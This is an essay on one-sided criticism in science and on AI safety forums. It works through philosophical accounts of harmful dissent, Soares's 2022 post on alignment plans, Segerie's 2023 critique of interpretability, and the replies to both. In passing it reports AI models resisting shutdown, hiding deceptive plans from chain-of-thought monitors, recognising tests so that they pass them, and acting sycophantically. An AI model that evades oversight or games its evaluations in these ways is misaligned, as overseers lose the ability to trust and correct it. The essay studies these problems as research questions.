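Biddle and Leuschner think such attacks slow science down in two ways. Scientists lose time to objections they have already answered, and their colleagues become afraid to study some hypotheses or to state conclusions firmly. The formula above leaves out the second harm, which matters here because frightened researchers hide their disagreements, while people who write one-sided posts usually hope to bring disagreements into the open.

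They argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
3. It tries to avoid mistakes that would hurt industry at the expense of mistakes that would hurt the public.
4. These two kinds of mistake mostly hurt different people.

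Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. In one comparison, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is suspected of causing harm because it resembles oestrogen. Toxicologists' standards require animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

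Biddle and Leuschner accept that even dissent based on poor research can help by provoking discussion. Shoddy arguments against Einstein's account of simultaneity would do little harm today, because no powerful group would gain by promoting them. Most one-sided forum posts are probably harmless for the same reason.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, that no test of this kind reliably separates bad dissent from good. Miller (2021) sets out their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, threaten drug companies' profits, so the third condition misses two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Climate dissent helps fossil fuel companies but hurts alternative energy companies. The second condition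 is hard to apply because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, as in the dispute over Mann's graph, where one group sees a signal and another sees noise.

Miller points out that the missed cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that the four conditions together are enough to make dissent harmful. But a test that misses such clear cases isn't much use for finding harmful dissent.

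A simpler rule against dissenters with a financial stake would work no better. Furman notes in a review of *The Fight against Doubt* that it would also exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. De Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude that societies can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent as long as people trust scientists, and that earning that trust is the more useful task.

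The planted-fault post shows how hard the third condition is to apply. If an AI company cited the post as a reason to skip audits and one of its models later injured people, the post would seem to have protected industry and harmed the public. But if companies had been using easy planted-fault tests to reassure the public, the same post would have threatened their interests.

Other philosophers have tried to save the idea. Miller replaces the conditions about industry with two broader ones, which require dissent to come from a politically legitimate process and to spread the risks of error fairly. A third condition requires standards of evidence that don't rule out an unwelcome result in advance. Miller gives the example of a researcher who broke this condition when testing genetically modified corn on ladybugs. In the first experiment, nearly all the ladybugs had died after eight days, so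 the researcher stopped recording the next experiment after seven days and declared the corn safe.

Nash's *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* argues that acting against some dissent can be reasonable, because leaving it alone can also be dangerous. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* attributes the harm to skewed research and effective publicity. In this view, severe consequences and hidden agendas can make the harm more likely but don't define it. This account comes uncomfortably close to describing a deliberately one-sided post, whose author skews the case and hopes many people will read it.

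Replying to bad arguments can also do harm. In *On the Perils of Engaging*, Aird (2025) argues that philosophers who discuss whether to engage with challenges such as climate denial have neglected the risks to onlookers. A long exchange with experts might, for instance, make a weak claim look like one side of a serious controversy, so a correction that took two hours to write could leave some readers more confused than before.

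Much of this dispute is about how outsiders can recognise harmful dissent without silencing useful critics. Authors can judge their own posts more easily because they know what they left out.

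## A 2022 case of criticising imagined versions of colleagues' plans

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on 12 July 2022, that hardly anyone working on alignment was tackling what he saw as its central problem. He went through about a dozen plans, mostly in short dialogues between himself and an "imaginary" version of the researcher behind each one. He believed his main claim, but he expected to get some of his colleagues' views wrong and warned readers about the dialogues. He showed the draft to only a few of the people in it.

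### The sharp left turn

Soares had described the problem a month earlier in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some AI will eventually become good enough at fields like physics and bioengineering to threaten the whole world, without specific training for its most skilled feats. Humans likewise reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this jump in ability the "sharp left turn". He predicts that the AI's abilities will carry over to the new situations it can then reach, but its good behaviour won't.

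His main analogy is human evolution. Apes that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants, so natural selection favoured those appetites. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction, but they still didn't care how many copies of their genes they left, and they invented condoms. Their intelligence worked well in a world full of new technology, but their old appetites no longer reliably led to more children.

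Soares then imagines a company that trains its AI systems to let certain characters remove them from video games, as practice for letting people shut them down. The training works, and the company decides that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, what the AI learned about thinking clearly still works, but the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares thinks this would happen because many tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing similar pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its designers had in mind. A capable AI also has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, since it can't achieve much once it is off.

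The idea is hard to test because Soares doesn't expect much warning. He wrote that he wouldn't be reassured if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He admitted that sceptics would therefore probably stay sceptical until it was too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't name those levels beforehand and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. Three years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger wrote that he thought people could still oversee the models of the day by reading through what they had done. Researchers had little evidence to settle the matter, so they had to rely on understanding one another's arguments.

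### The imaginary researchers

In the first dialogue, an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests making AI truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to build an AI that would keep pursuing any chosen goal after the sharp left turn, even a goal as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. He concludes that the real Cotton-Barratt is "just failing to engage with this hard problem".

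Some of the characters resemble real people less closely than this one does. One character, which Soares calls "fairly straw", speaks for both Rohin Shah and another researcher, Richard Ngo. An imaginary Ryan Greenblatt explains a plan associated with Paul Christiano, because Christiano was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. Soares took the views of Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar from private conversations.

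Soares wrote near the top of the post that he was probably "rounding them to stupider versions of themselves", and apologised to anyone he had misrepresented. He called everyone he criticised virtuous, and admitted at the end that he was putting less effort than he should into passing their ideological Turing tests. He explained in a footnote that he had shown a few people their dialogues, but that this had delayed the post and he had other posts waiting.

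Only one section has real quotations. Soares couldn't understand Stuart Armstrong's work from what Armstrong had published, so he sent a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. They asked him to use their own words. Soares took the resulting delay as evidence that checking the other sections wasn't worth the time. He hoped people would correct his mistakes in the comments.

### Corrections of fact

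Soares liked John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to form the same basic concepts. If they do, people might be able to find a concept like "diamond" inside an AI and point the AI towards it. But Soares's imaginary Wentworth admits that he mostly works on describing human values. The real Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on that, and it had just come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He was mostly studying how minds come to represent abstractions, which is close to what Soares wanted someone to do.

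This mistake affected the post's conclusion. In a footnote, Soares counted at least nine plans that assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, and only about three, all supported by MIRI, that attacked part of it. He added natural abstractions as a possible fourth, but wrote that nobody was spending much time on it. That line was still there in 2025.

Two people who had worked on truthful AI replied that they had never offered it as a solution to the hard part of alignment. One was the main author of their paper's appendix on alignment, which predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of the difficulties alignment researchers had already found. Soares could have avoided his mistake by reading the appendix, though the mistake was partly excusable because the appendix also suggested that truthfulness might solve alignment outright.

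The other was Cotton-Barratt, who answered Soares on the EA Forum the next day. He agreed that he wasn't working on the hard part, but not that he had missed the point. He couldn't see the problem clearly enough to attack it directly, and thought that people who tried too early might do irrelevant work. He preferred to work on related questions and check back from time to time. His answer showed that what had looked like a misunderstanding was a disagreement about when to attack a problem.

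Armstrong's reply suggests that quoting someone does not always prevent misunderstanding. He and Gorman wanted AI systems to work out several ways of extending what they had learned about people's wishes to new situations. In their test, an image classifier learned from faces whose expressions always matched the words written on them. It then saw smiling faces with "SAD" written on them, and had to recognise that its labels could have referred to either the expression or the word. Soares summed up the practical side as getting classifiers to ask people for help with ambiguous images. Armstrong apologised for again failing to explain himself, and said that asking people was a minor part of the method that he had repeatedly tried to play down.

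Even the section with the most checking ended in a misdescription, though readers could compare the summary with Armstrong's own words a few paragraphs earlier. They could not do this for the imaginary Eric Drexler, who proposes dividing AI into separate services so that no single system becomes dangerous. One commenter thought MIRI had continually misrepresented Drexler's ideas, and that this was among the most likely ways it could have set the field back while meaning well.

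### Disagreements that came to light

Shah's reply explained much of his disagreement with Soares. He guessed that Soares believed there was essentially one natural structure for advanced abilities, which almost any very capable AI would end up with. Shah doubted this and thought the sharp left turn unlikely. If several structures are possible and the dangerous one is only the default, closer oversight during training might lead to a safer one. But he agreed that his plans probably wouldn't help much if Soares was right. Arguing about whether there is only one such structure is more useful than arguing about whether Shah has noticed the problem.

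Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%, and was unsure how far past human ability an AI would get before a sharp left turn. He and Shah both objected to a line in which the character representing them both doesn't see why Soares is worried. They were worried too, but didn't see why Soares was so confident. The caricature had turned a disagreement about probability into one about whether there was any danger. Calling Shah an optimist after the AI Impacts interviews could have a similar effect.

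Another disagreement was about where an AI's abilities will come from. The imaginary Hebbar argues that if each step of training makes an AI both more capable and better behaved, it will end up both. Soares expects much of its ability to come from elsewhere, just as people get much of theirs from culture and textbooks instead of their genes. One commenter saw this belief as a reason Soares thought the problem was so hard. Another hadn't grasped its importance before.

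A commenter also criticised the analogy with evolution, arguing that training an AI is more like a person growing up, because evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding but did not choose their goals directly. The commenter added that there are billions of human lives to learn from but only one human evolution, and that someone who loves dogs probably wouldn't wipe them out after suddenly gaining enormous power. Another commenter replied that people do hide what they want, such as a gay man in a hostile community who pretends to be straight until he can leave.

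Some readers learned things that the main participants already knew. One tried to write a plan for training an AI to make diamonds, and realised partway through that the AI's most important abilities might come from a process the training didn't control. They had seen versions of this argument before but hadn't understood it. Michael Cohen, whose work Soares hadn't discussed, replied that he had designed an agent that provably wouldn't try to kill everyone if one setting was high enough. The design wasn't yet practical, but he was amazed that almost nobody in effective altruism talked about it.

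### An uncharitable summary that worked

Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote the longest reply. ARC was working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a plan to train a "reporter" that tells people what an AI model knows. Soares objected that training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step and might not be able to correct new abilities that came from somewhere else. He also argued that the reporter might no longer be able to interpret the model after the sharp left turn, just as a brain scanner that shows what an ape sees might not reveal what a human is thinking about mathematics.

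Christiano listed four other places that abilities might come from. A model might search for good strategies internally, for example, or find better ways to think. He explained why none of these seemed fatal to ELK. If a model is aligned so far, for instance, it will also want its new ways of thinking to stay aligned, and will help look for ways to keep them so. He then set out four things that Soares might believe:

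- One of these examples is worse for ELK than Christiano thinks.
- There are other, worse examples.
- The danger is real, but nobody can give a concrete example of it.
- No single problem is fatal, but together they are too much.

Each of these would call for a different reply from Christiano, so the two could start from the list. Christiano complained mainly that Soares's argument was too vague to assess. Years earlier, he had told AI Impacts that even people who tried hard mostly failed to understand MIRI's side. Now he suspected that he understood Soares and Yudkowsky better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but he still couldn't tell whether they had a better argument than the one he had read.

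Christiano recommended working on the hardest concrete difficulties that researchers could understand. Wentworth gave a summary of this that he called uncharitable, that Christiano was assuming that making the problem concrete wasn't itself the hard part, and asked whether he had missed something. He then gave another such summary, that Christiano wanted to ignore any evidence that nobody could yet formalise, like someone who claims to know nothing about an updated covid vaccine until a full clinical trial is over.

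Christiano didn't think these were great summaries. By "concrete" he meant that people should be able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it would make particular plans fail, not that it had to be "formalised". He would have been more sympathetic if Soares had noticed the sharp left turn by watching many plans fail, but he thought existing plans failed for simpler reasons. He also gave his own caricature, which he labelled as unfair. In it, a cryptographer wants to stop a known method of intercepting messages, and a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth replied, "This was a good reply, I basically buy it."

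This exchange took up little of anyone else's time, since Christiano was already in the conversation and his correction appeared directly below the summary. The bluntness may also have helped. Wentworth had apparently read "concrete" as "formalised" without noticing, so he couldn't have asked what the word meant. Spelling out his whole interpretation let Christiano see where it went wrong. An equally complete friendly summary would have done the same, though, and Wentworth's question mattered at least as much as his uncharitable wording.

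The disagreement continued elsewhere in the thread, where Wentworth argued that Christiano's way of working ignored a whole class of useful evidence. Christiano agreed with another commenter that a big crux was how well anyone understood the problem. He thought this explained why Soares and Yudkowsky saw him as avoiding the main difficulty, and why he thought they were too vague to know what that difficulty was.

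### Quotation or paraphrase

In a later review on LessWrong, a reader said they would be embarrassed to publish a post criticising imaginary paraphrases. They preferred Soares's post to no post, but thought critics should quote what people had published. The reader argued that critics don't have to pass an ideological Turing test, because even a critic with a mistaken picture of someone can reason carefully about that person's text. They added that quotations show the audience that the criticised text is real.

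Another reader agreed about posts that answer one person, but thought that checking every section of such a broad survey would take too much work. They thought Soares had done better to warn readers and let people object in the comments. This reader also asked whether anyone had felt misrepresented. They had skimmed the comments, found mostly arguments about substance, and given up fairly quickly. Wentworth, Armstrong and the truthful AI appendix's author had all corrected Soares in those comments. If someone looking for corrections could miss them, ordinary readers probably did too.

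Others were grateful that Soares had engaged with his colleagues' work at all. One reviewer called this rare and worried that researchers whose salaries and status depend on their projects find it hard to admit that the projects aren't working. The person who chose the post for LessWrong's curated list feared a field in which everyone politely leaves everyone else alone and many people waste their time. They thought it was good that Soares hadn't waited until he could pass everyone's ideological Turing test.

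The praise is deserved, but the reviewer who wanted quotations was asking for less than that test requires. Soares could have quoted the appendix on truthful AI, for example. Quotation wouldn't have worked for views he had heard only in conversation, such as Hubinger's and Hebbar's. He would have had to ask the people who held them, or summarise what he remembered more briefly, without invented speech.

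### What checking would have changed

Soares estimated how long checking would take partly from Armstrong's section, which was probably unusually slow to check because Soares didn't understand the work at first. He also imagined revising each dialogue until it passed an ideological Turing test. It would have been much quicker to send each person their own dialogue, ask only whether it described their work correctly, and publish a week later whether or not they answered. Wentworth could have fixed his in two sentences, and Ngo and Shah could have changed "worried" to "confident".

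A private check might have moved some of the argument into email, where other people couldn't learn from it. But it wouldn't have removed the main disagreements, because Shah, Ngo and Christiano were mostly answering what Soares believed. He gave them a reason to reply by naming them and making a definite claim about their work, and he could have done both while describing their work accurately. Wentworth and Armstrong, by contrast, had to use their replies to the sections about them to explain what they really did.

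Soares also knew whom to ask, so by the account in the previous section, corrections from the people he named don't count in the post's favour. Publishing did bring out things he probably wouldn't have learned by asking them, including the case against the evolution analogy, Cohen's neglected design and Wentworth's exchange with Christiano. None of these depended on his misdescribing anyone.

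## A 2023 case of overstated claims against interpretability research

In August 2023, a year after Soares warned readers that he might have got his colleagues' views wrong, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie warned readers that he had overstated his own. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) attacked one of the most popular kinds of AI safety research. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and many researchers hoped it would let them check whether an AI was deceiving people. Segerie thought that this and nearly every other reason for expecting the work to make AI safer was weak.

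In his opening note, Segerie wrote that he knew the subject well and had "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong". He wanted readers to dispute precise points and didn't want to spend time qualifying every statement. He also used memes because he thought safety ideas were boring and spread badly. He named three parts of the post he was most confident about, but didn't say which claims he had exaggerated.

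Segerie thanked 14 people for feedback and discussion. One was Stephen Casper, whose critical essays on the field he had reread before starting. Another was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had published a list of 20 "theories of impact", or ways that interpretability might reduce risk. The post began as a critique of that list, so Segerie, unlike Soares, had consulted the main person he was criticising. He also admitted that some of the ideas he attacked had no supporters, and apologised for the adversarial tone.

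### What Segerie claimed

Segerie's broadest claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Nanda's list included predicting what future AI systems will be like. Segerie replied that researchers mostly explained surprises after they happened. For example, they noticed "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, and then looked inside the network to find out why.

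Segerie also thought that catching a deceptive AI this way was out of reach. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. An AI might not be thinking about deception when researchers look. Hubinger had compared this to a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found a deceptive model, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

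Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features (the concepts it represents internally) and check for dangerous ones. Segerie called this plan doomed because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. A system could also be deceptive without having any single dangerous part.

He argued that interpretability might even do harm by giving companies a false sense of control or helping them build more powerful AI. Research on induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, had already led to better model designs.

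Finally, he thought the field attracted too many newcomers. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. He instead recommended work on governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and public outreach, and wrote that two YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined.

His conclusion was much milder. He wrote that there should probably be "a non-zero amount of researchers" in the field, and that he wasn't attacking them. The same title could have fit an argument for halving the field or for closing it down.

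### The replies

Several comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* came from people who did this research or worked alongside those who did. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had merged with Rohin Shah into one imaginary character, disagreed strongly. He thought it was a mistake to demand a list of uses for a new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie answered that this would excuse any research. Ngo replied that people should look for deep problems on which they can get quick feedback from reality, as they can in interpretability. Although he disagreed with Segerie's argument, he agreed that, on Segerie's numbers, too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

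Ngo wished that Segerie had made his claims more carefully, "so that I could respond to them more clearly". He saw sensible arguments mixed with unjustified assertions and straw men. His example of a straw man was Segerie's remark that he didn't understand how looking at random bits of a model would help with deception. Segerie had taken the phrase from Nanda's list and accurately quoted the whole passage, in which Nanda presents the idea as a fallback in case interpretability proves harder than he hopes. Segerie had also consulted Nanda.

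Ngo's complaint counts against overstatement as a method, because strong claims are supposed to be easier to answer. Many of Segerie's claims were strong but not definite. Ngo pointed out that nobody can refute "I don't see how this would work" until someone invents the technique.

Segerie also criticised DeepMind and OpenAI for doing interpretability and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind, replied, speaking only for himself. He saw the research as a bet on tools that would improve other safety methods. In one such method, two AIs debate in front of a judge, and interpretability might let each challenge the other's unstated reasoning as well as its arguments. After an accident, it might help people work out whether an AI had deceived them or lacked the relevant information. He was keen on practical tasks because researchers who have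 misunderstood a model will fail at them.

Shah also identified a deeper disagreement. Segerie had complained that interpretability could help people build more powerful AI, and that an AI trained against such tools might learn to fool them. Both complaints apply to any technique for building aligned AI. Shah guessed that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI progress, and wished Segerie had instead written against almost every theory of impact for alignment work. Segerie largely accepted this, but he ranked a pause below coordination and a culture of safety. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had picked interpretability as "a comparatively narrow target to train my writing".

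Near the end of the post, Segerie had said that part of his argument applied to alignment in general, but he hadn't defended that claim. As with Garriga-Alonso's argument by induction, readers had to draw out the most important view. If the post had claimed that governance deserved more of the money, readers could have disputed that from the start.

Hubinger thought the post was well done but mostly disagreed with it. He expected that governments might come to rely on safety evaluations, and that good evaluations would probably need interpretability. He also objected that Segerie had quoted him selectively. Segerie reported how hard Hubinger thought it was to find deception by looking inside a model, but left out that Hubinger thought the other methods were even harder. One of these is reading an AI's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hubinger thought that training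 an AI not to write down deceptive plans might just make it better at hiding them. Hubinger wasn't among the 14 people Segerie thanked, and asking him could have caught the omission.

The organiser of the latest ARENA course corrected what Segerie had inferred from its final projects. The projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't even have to be about safety. Participants left with mixed views of interpretability but were more consistently positive about technical safety research. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety work, but accepted that the course might have focused on it too much. Segerie's count was right, but it was weak evidence that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety research.

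Ryan Greenblatt shared much of Segerie's pessimism but made a more precise claim. He limited it to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its smallest parts upwards. He said success would require researchers to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part well enough to build an AI as good as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations fell far short of his standard, even for parts that researchers had hand-picked. Anyone who had explained a random part that well could have cited the result against him.

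Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read the post to see if it would change his mind. It mostly didn't. He thought that if past work was unimpressive, people could do better work, and that Segerie had barely criticised the plan he had in mind, which was to find where an AI represents its goal and replace that goal with a better one. Demski still thought that everyone considering the field should read the post.

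### A debate in person

The post also led to a public debate at a LessWrong event on 23 September 2023. The moderator paired Segerie with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, because Bushnaq disagreed with him. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie opened by strengthening the argument that Ngo had called a straw man. He said that looking at random parts clearly wouldn't be enough, so researchers would have to check every type of feature.

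Bushnaq conceded that most published interpretability was very bad, and said that it was currently "of no practical use for anything". But he thought this was normal for a new science, and that researchers were looking at the wrong units. In the debate, he compared studying single neurons to studying a laptop's transistors one by one to find which belongs to the web browser. Someone who worked out how transistor activity maps onto program code would find separate programs that are much easier to understand.

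Segerie suggested that some of a network's skills might have no short description, just as strong chess players memorise many endgames. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some facts this way, but he expected the rest to be more like program code. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to the same text, would work like a giant lookup table and fail on anything new. GPT-3 handles new text, so Bushnaq inferred that it must be running something much simpler than its parameter count suggests.

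Segerie thought it would be easier to write a program from scratch than to decipher an existing network, and Bushnaq thought the reverse. Much of their disagreement depended on whether trained networks have short descriptions. That is a more useful question than whether interpretability has achieved anything yet, on which they largely agreed.

### Segerie marks his own claims

LessWrong's annual review aims to judge the lasting value of posts better than their early votes do. Posts become eligible after about a year, so the review at the end of 2024 covered those from 2023. The site prominently features the top fifty or so. For a one-sided post, the delay also gives the author a reason to revisit it once there is new evidence. Segerie's post was selected, and he reviewed it himself.

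Segerie was still very happy to have written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect". He went through the post section by section and rated how likely each claim was to have been right:

| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future AI systems | Over 90% |
| AI safety needs a more varied mix of technical research | Over 90% |
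| Interpretability can give a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| It is probably better to do things without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Detecting deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all of a model's features isn't feasible | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% |
| Once interpretability is useful, it will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% |

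A table like this would have helped readers in 2023. He was now unsure of the main claim in two of the three parts he had been most confident about, the ones on detecting deception and listing features. He still stood by most of the third, his list of better things to work on.

He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for deception, and suggested saying instead that looking for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability. He could have made this narrower claim in the first place, and it would have directly addressed Hubinger's view that methods other than interpretability were harder.

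New experiments seem to have changed his mind more than the comments did. He mainly credited sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features and worked much better than he had expected. He was also surprised by how well simple detectors, called probes, caught "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. He did concede Ngo's point that he should have been more charitable about the value of understanding models better, but he didn't say what had persuaded him.

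The author was rating his own work. For example, he gave high ratings to many of his alternatives to interpretability, although Ngo had complained that he only asserted their value. Another reviewer, who had been thinking seriously about interpretability since mid-2023, listed the post as perhaps their third most important early influence, because reading an opposing opinion had helped them sharpen their own. By 2025 they disagreed with many of its claims and weren't sure they would still recommend it, but they wished there were more sceptical writing like it because some of the field's main work isn't peer reviewed.

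### The argument continues

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, praised Segerie's post as largely well argued and then answered three general objections he drew from it: that an AI could hide deception from any tool, that completely explaining a large network would take too many resources, and that progress is too slow. He had the most sympathy for the last. But he argued that to refute such a general claim, he only had to describe a plausible future in which it fails, even if that future was less likely than not.

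Vaintrob used an engineering analogy to answer the objection that interpretability takes too many resources. People can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of the crystals in its steel. Deception might likewise depend on a few large-scale processes that researchers could monitor with modest resources, without explaining every neuron. He concluded that the world needs some fundamental interpretability research. Segerie had already accepted this when he called for a "non-zero" number of researchers, so answering his most general claims did little to settle how many there should be.

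Christopher Potts of Stanford defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a draft written for a meeting of researchers, which he posted in the hope of starting a wider discussion. He did not mention Segerie. Potts argued that interpretability had already improved AI models, and one of his examples was the better designs that came from studying induction heads. Segerie had listed the same result as a harm. They agreed that the research had led to better designs but disagreed about whether more capable AI was a good thing.

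Potts conceded that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the model. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams testing its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

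Nanda's expectations fell too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had written that recent breakthroughs put interpretability on the right track and gave it a real chance of success. Nanda replied in 2025 that he no longer thought it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The tools miss things, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He thought testing an AI's behaviour had equally serious problems, so people should combine several imperfect methods. Introducing an interview with him that September, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought his most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

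Around the start of December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with practical tasks. They thought in hindsight that judging sparse autoencoders on technical scores had greatly slowed their progress in 2024. They learned more when they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, though much of what they learned was disappointing. For instance, they had predicted that detectors built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only if those fail. This is close to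 Segerie's advice to do without interpretability where possible.

Their main example supports his argument less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The behavioural tests had missed this, and examining the model's internals helped to fix them. But *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasises that the method was simple and didn't require anyone to understand the whole model.

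In a comment on the announcement, Ngo repeated his 2023 argument, this time citing Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Someone replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

In 2026 the blogger yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the new approach could combine the disadvantages of two others. Researchers would still do the extra work of looking inside models, but would have to compete on practical results with people who don't, so projects that teach people something about models without beating a simpler method would die out. yogesh's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit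 that it might describe things that aren't there, so it could fail both as an explanation and as a safety check. In 2023 Shah had expressed some sympathy for a version of this worry, held by colleagues who thought practical tasks would draw effort away from the field's fundamental problems. Nanda and colleagues do allow curiosity-led research, but they want it to have a time limit and a practical task to check the result.

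### What the post changed

Segerie's post clearly prompted the replies from Shah and Hubinger, the ARENA correction, the debate with Bushnaq, and Vaintrob's essay. By spring 2024, about 20 other posts had linked to it, including a reading list from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, but a link doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

It also anticipated much of what Potts and Nanda wrote in 2025. Nanda knew the arguments because he had given feedback on them, but he and his team attributed their change of direction mainly to their own disappointing results and to what newer AI models made possible. They also wrote that many others in academia and AI safety had helped them reach these conclusions, and linked to three examples from each, but this doesn't show how much any one critic influenced them.

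The turn might well have happened without Segerie. In May 2023, three months before his post, Daniel Filan (2023) interviewed Casper about how to tell whether interpretability was making progress, and about a benchmark that tests whether the tools can find faults planted in a network. Segerie reported that the research groups Redwood and Conjecture had already partly moved away from the field. When Shah, of Google DeepMind, answered the post, he already preferred practical tasks, a central idea of the 2025 announcement.

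Segerie most wanted fewer newcomers to choose interpretability, and it is hard to tell whether he had any effect. Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but it might have grown faster without the post. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on the pragmatic approach alone. ARENA did broaden its curriculum, as Segerie noted with pleasure in his review. Its organiser had said in the comments that they might do so, but did not say the post was the reason.

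Even where Segerie's post clearly had an effect, the exaggeration may not have caused it. In December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues published *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue about Greenblatt's more precise version of the pessimistic case. They set out to reach agreement or find the crux of their disagreement, and to identify projects whose success would change the pessimists' minds. Nanda took part from the beginning, and the dialogue drew 57 comments, compared with 92 on Segerie's post.

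## Forum rules that change who bears the cost

A forum's rules partly determine how many people answer a one-sided post and who they are. Rules can make objections easier or harder to write, and they can shift work from critics to authors or the other way round.

### Two votes instead of one

LessWrong readers can vote on a comment twice, once for its overall quality and once for whether they agree with it. Only the quality score affects how prominently the comment appears. On a site with a single vote, people who find a comment useful but wrong have to choose which opinion to express. If enough of them vote against it for being wrong, the comment sinks and fewer people read it.

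Suppose the invented post calling planted-fault tests worthless gets two replies, and the same 20 people vote on both. One reply comes from the researcher who ran a tool on planted and accidental faults and got similar results. All 20 find it useful, but only four agree with its conclusion that the tests work. In the other reply, someone writes only that the tests have always been a waste of time. Ten people find it useful, and 14 agree with it.

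Now give each reader only one vote. Half of them use it to judge quality and half to express agreement, and opinion divides in the same proportions within each half. The two replies get the same score:

| Reply | Quality | Agreement | Single combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from both kinds of fault | +20 | −12 | +4 |
| "A waste of time" | 0 | +8 | +4 |

With separate scores, unlike a combined score, the author can see that readers value the results but mostly don't accept the conclusion, and can ask them why.

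Agreement scores don't show which of a comment's claims people reject, and they may represent very few people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks fewer people vote at each step down a thread. In Habryka (2025), *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he guesses that in the arguments that worried him most, nearly all the votes by about the third level came from moderators and a handful of very active users, whose votes also count for more than a newcomer's. He isn't sure, because he doesn't look at who votes for what. If he is right, an author deep in an argument can easily mistake a few people's opinion for the whole site's.

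### When a leading figure posts

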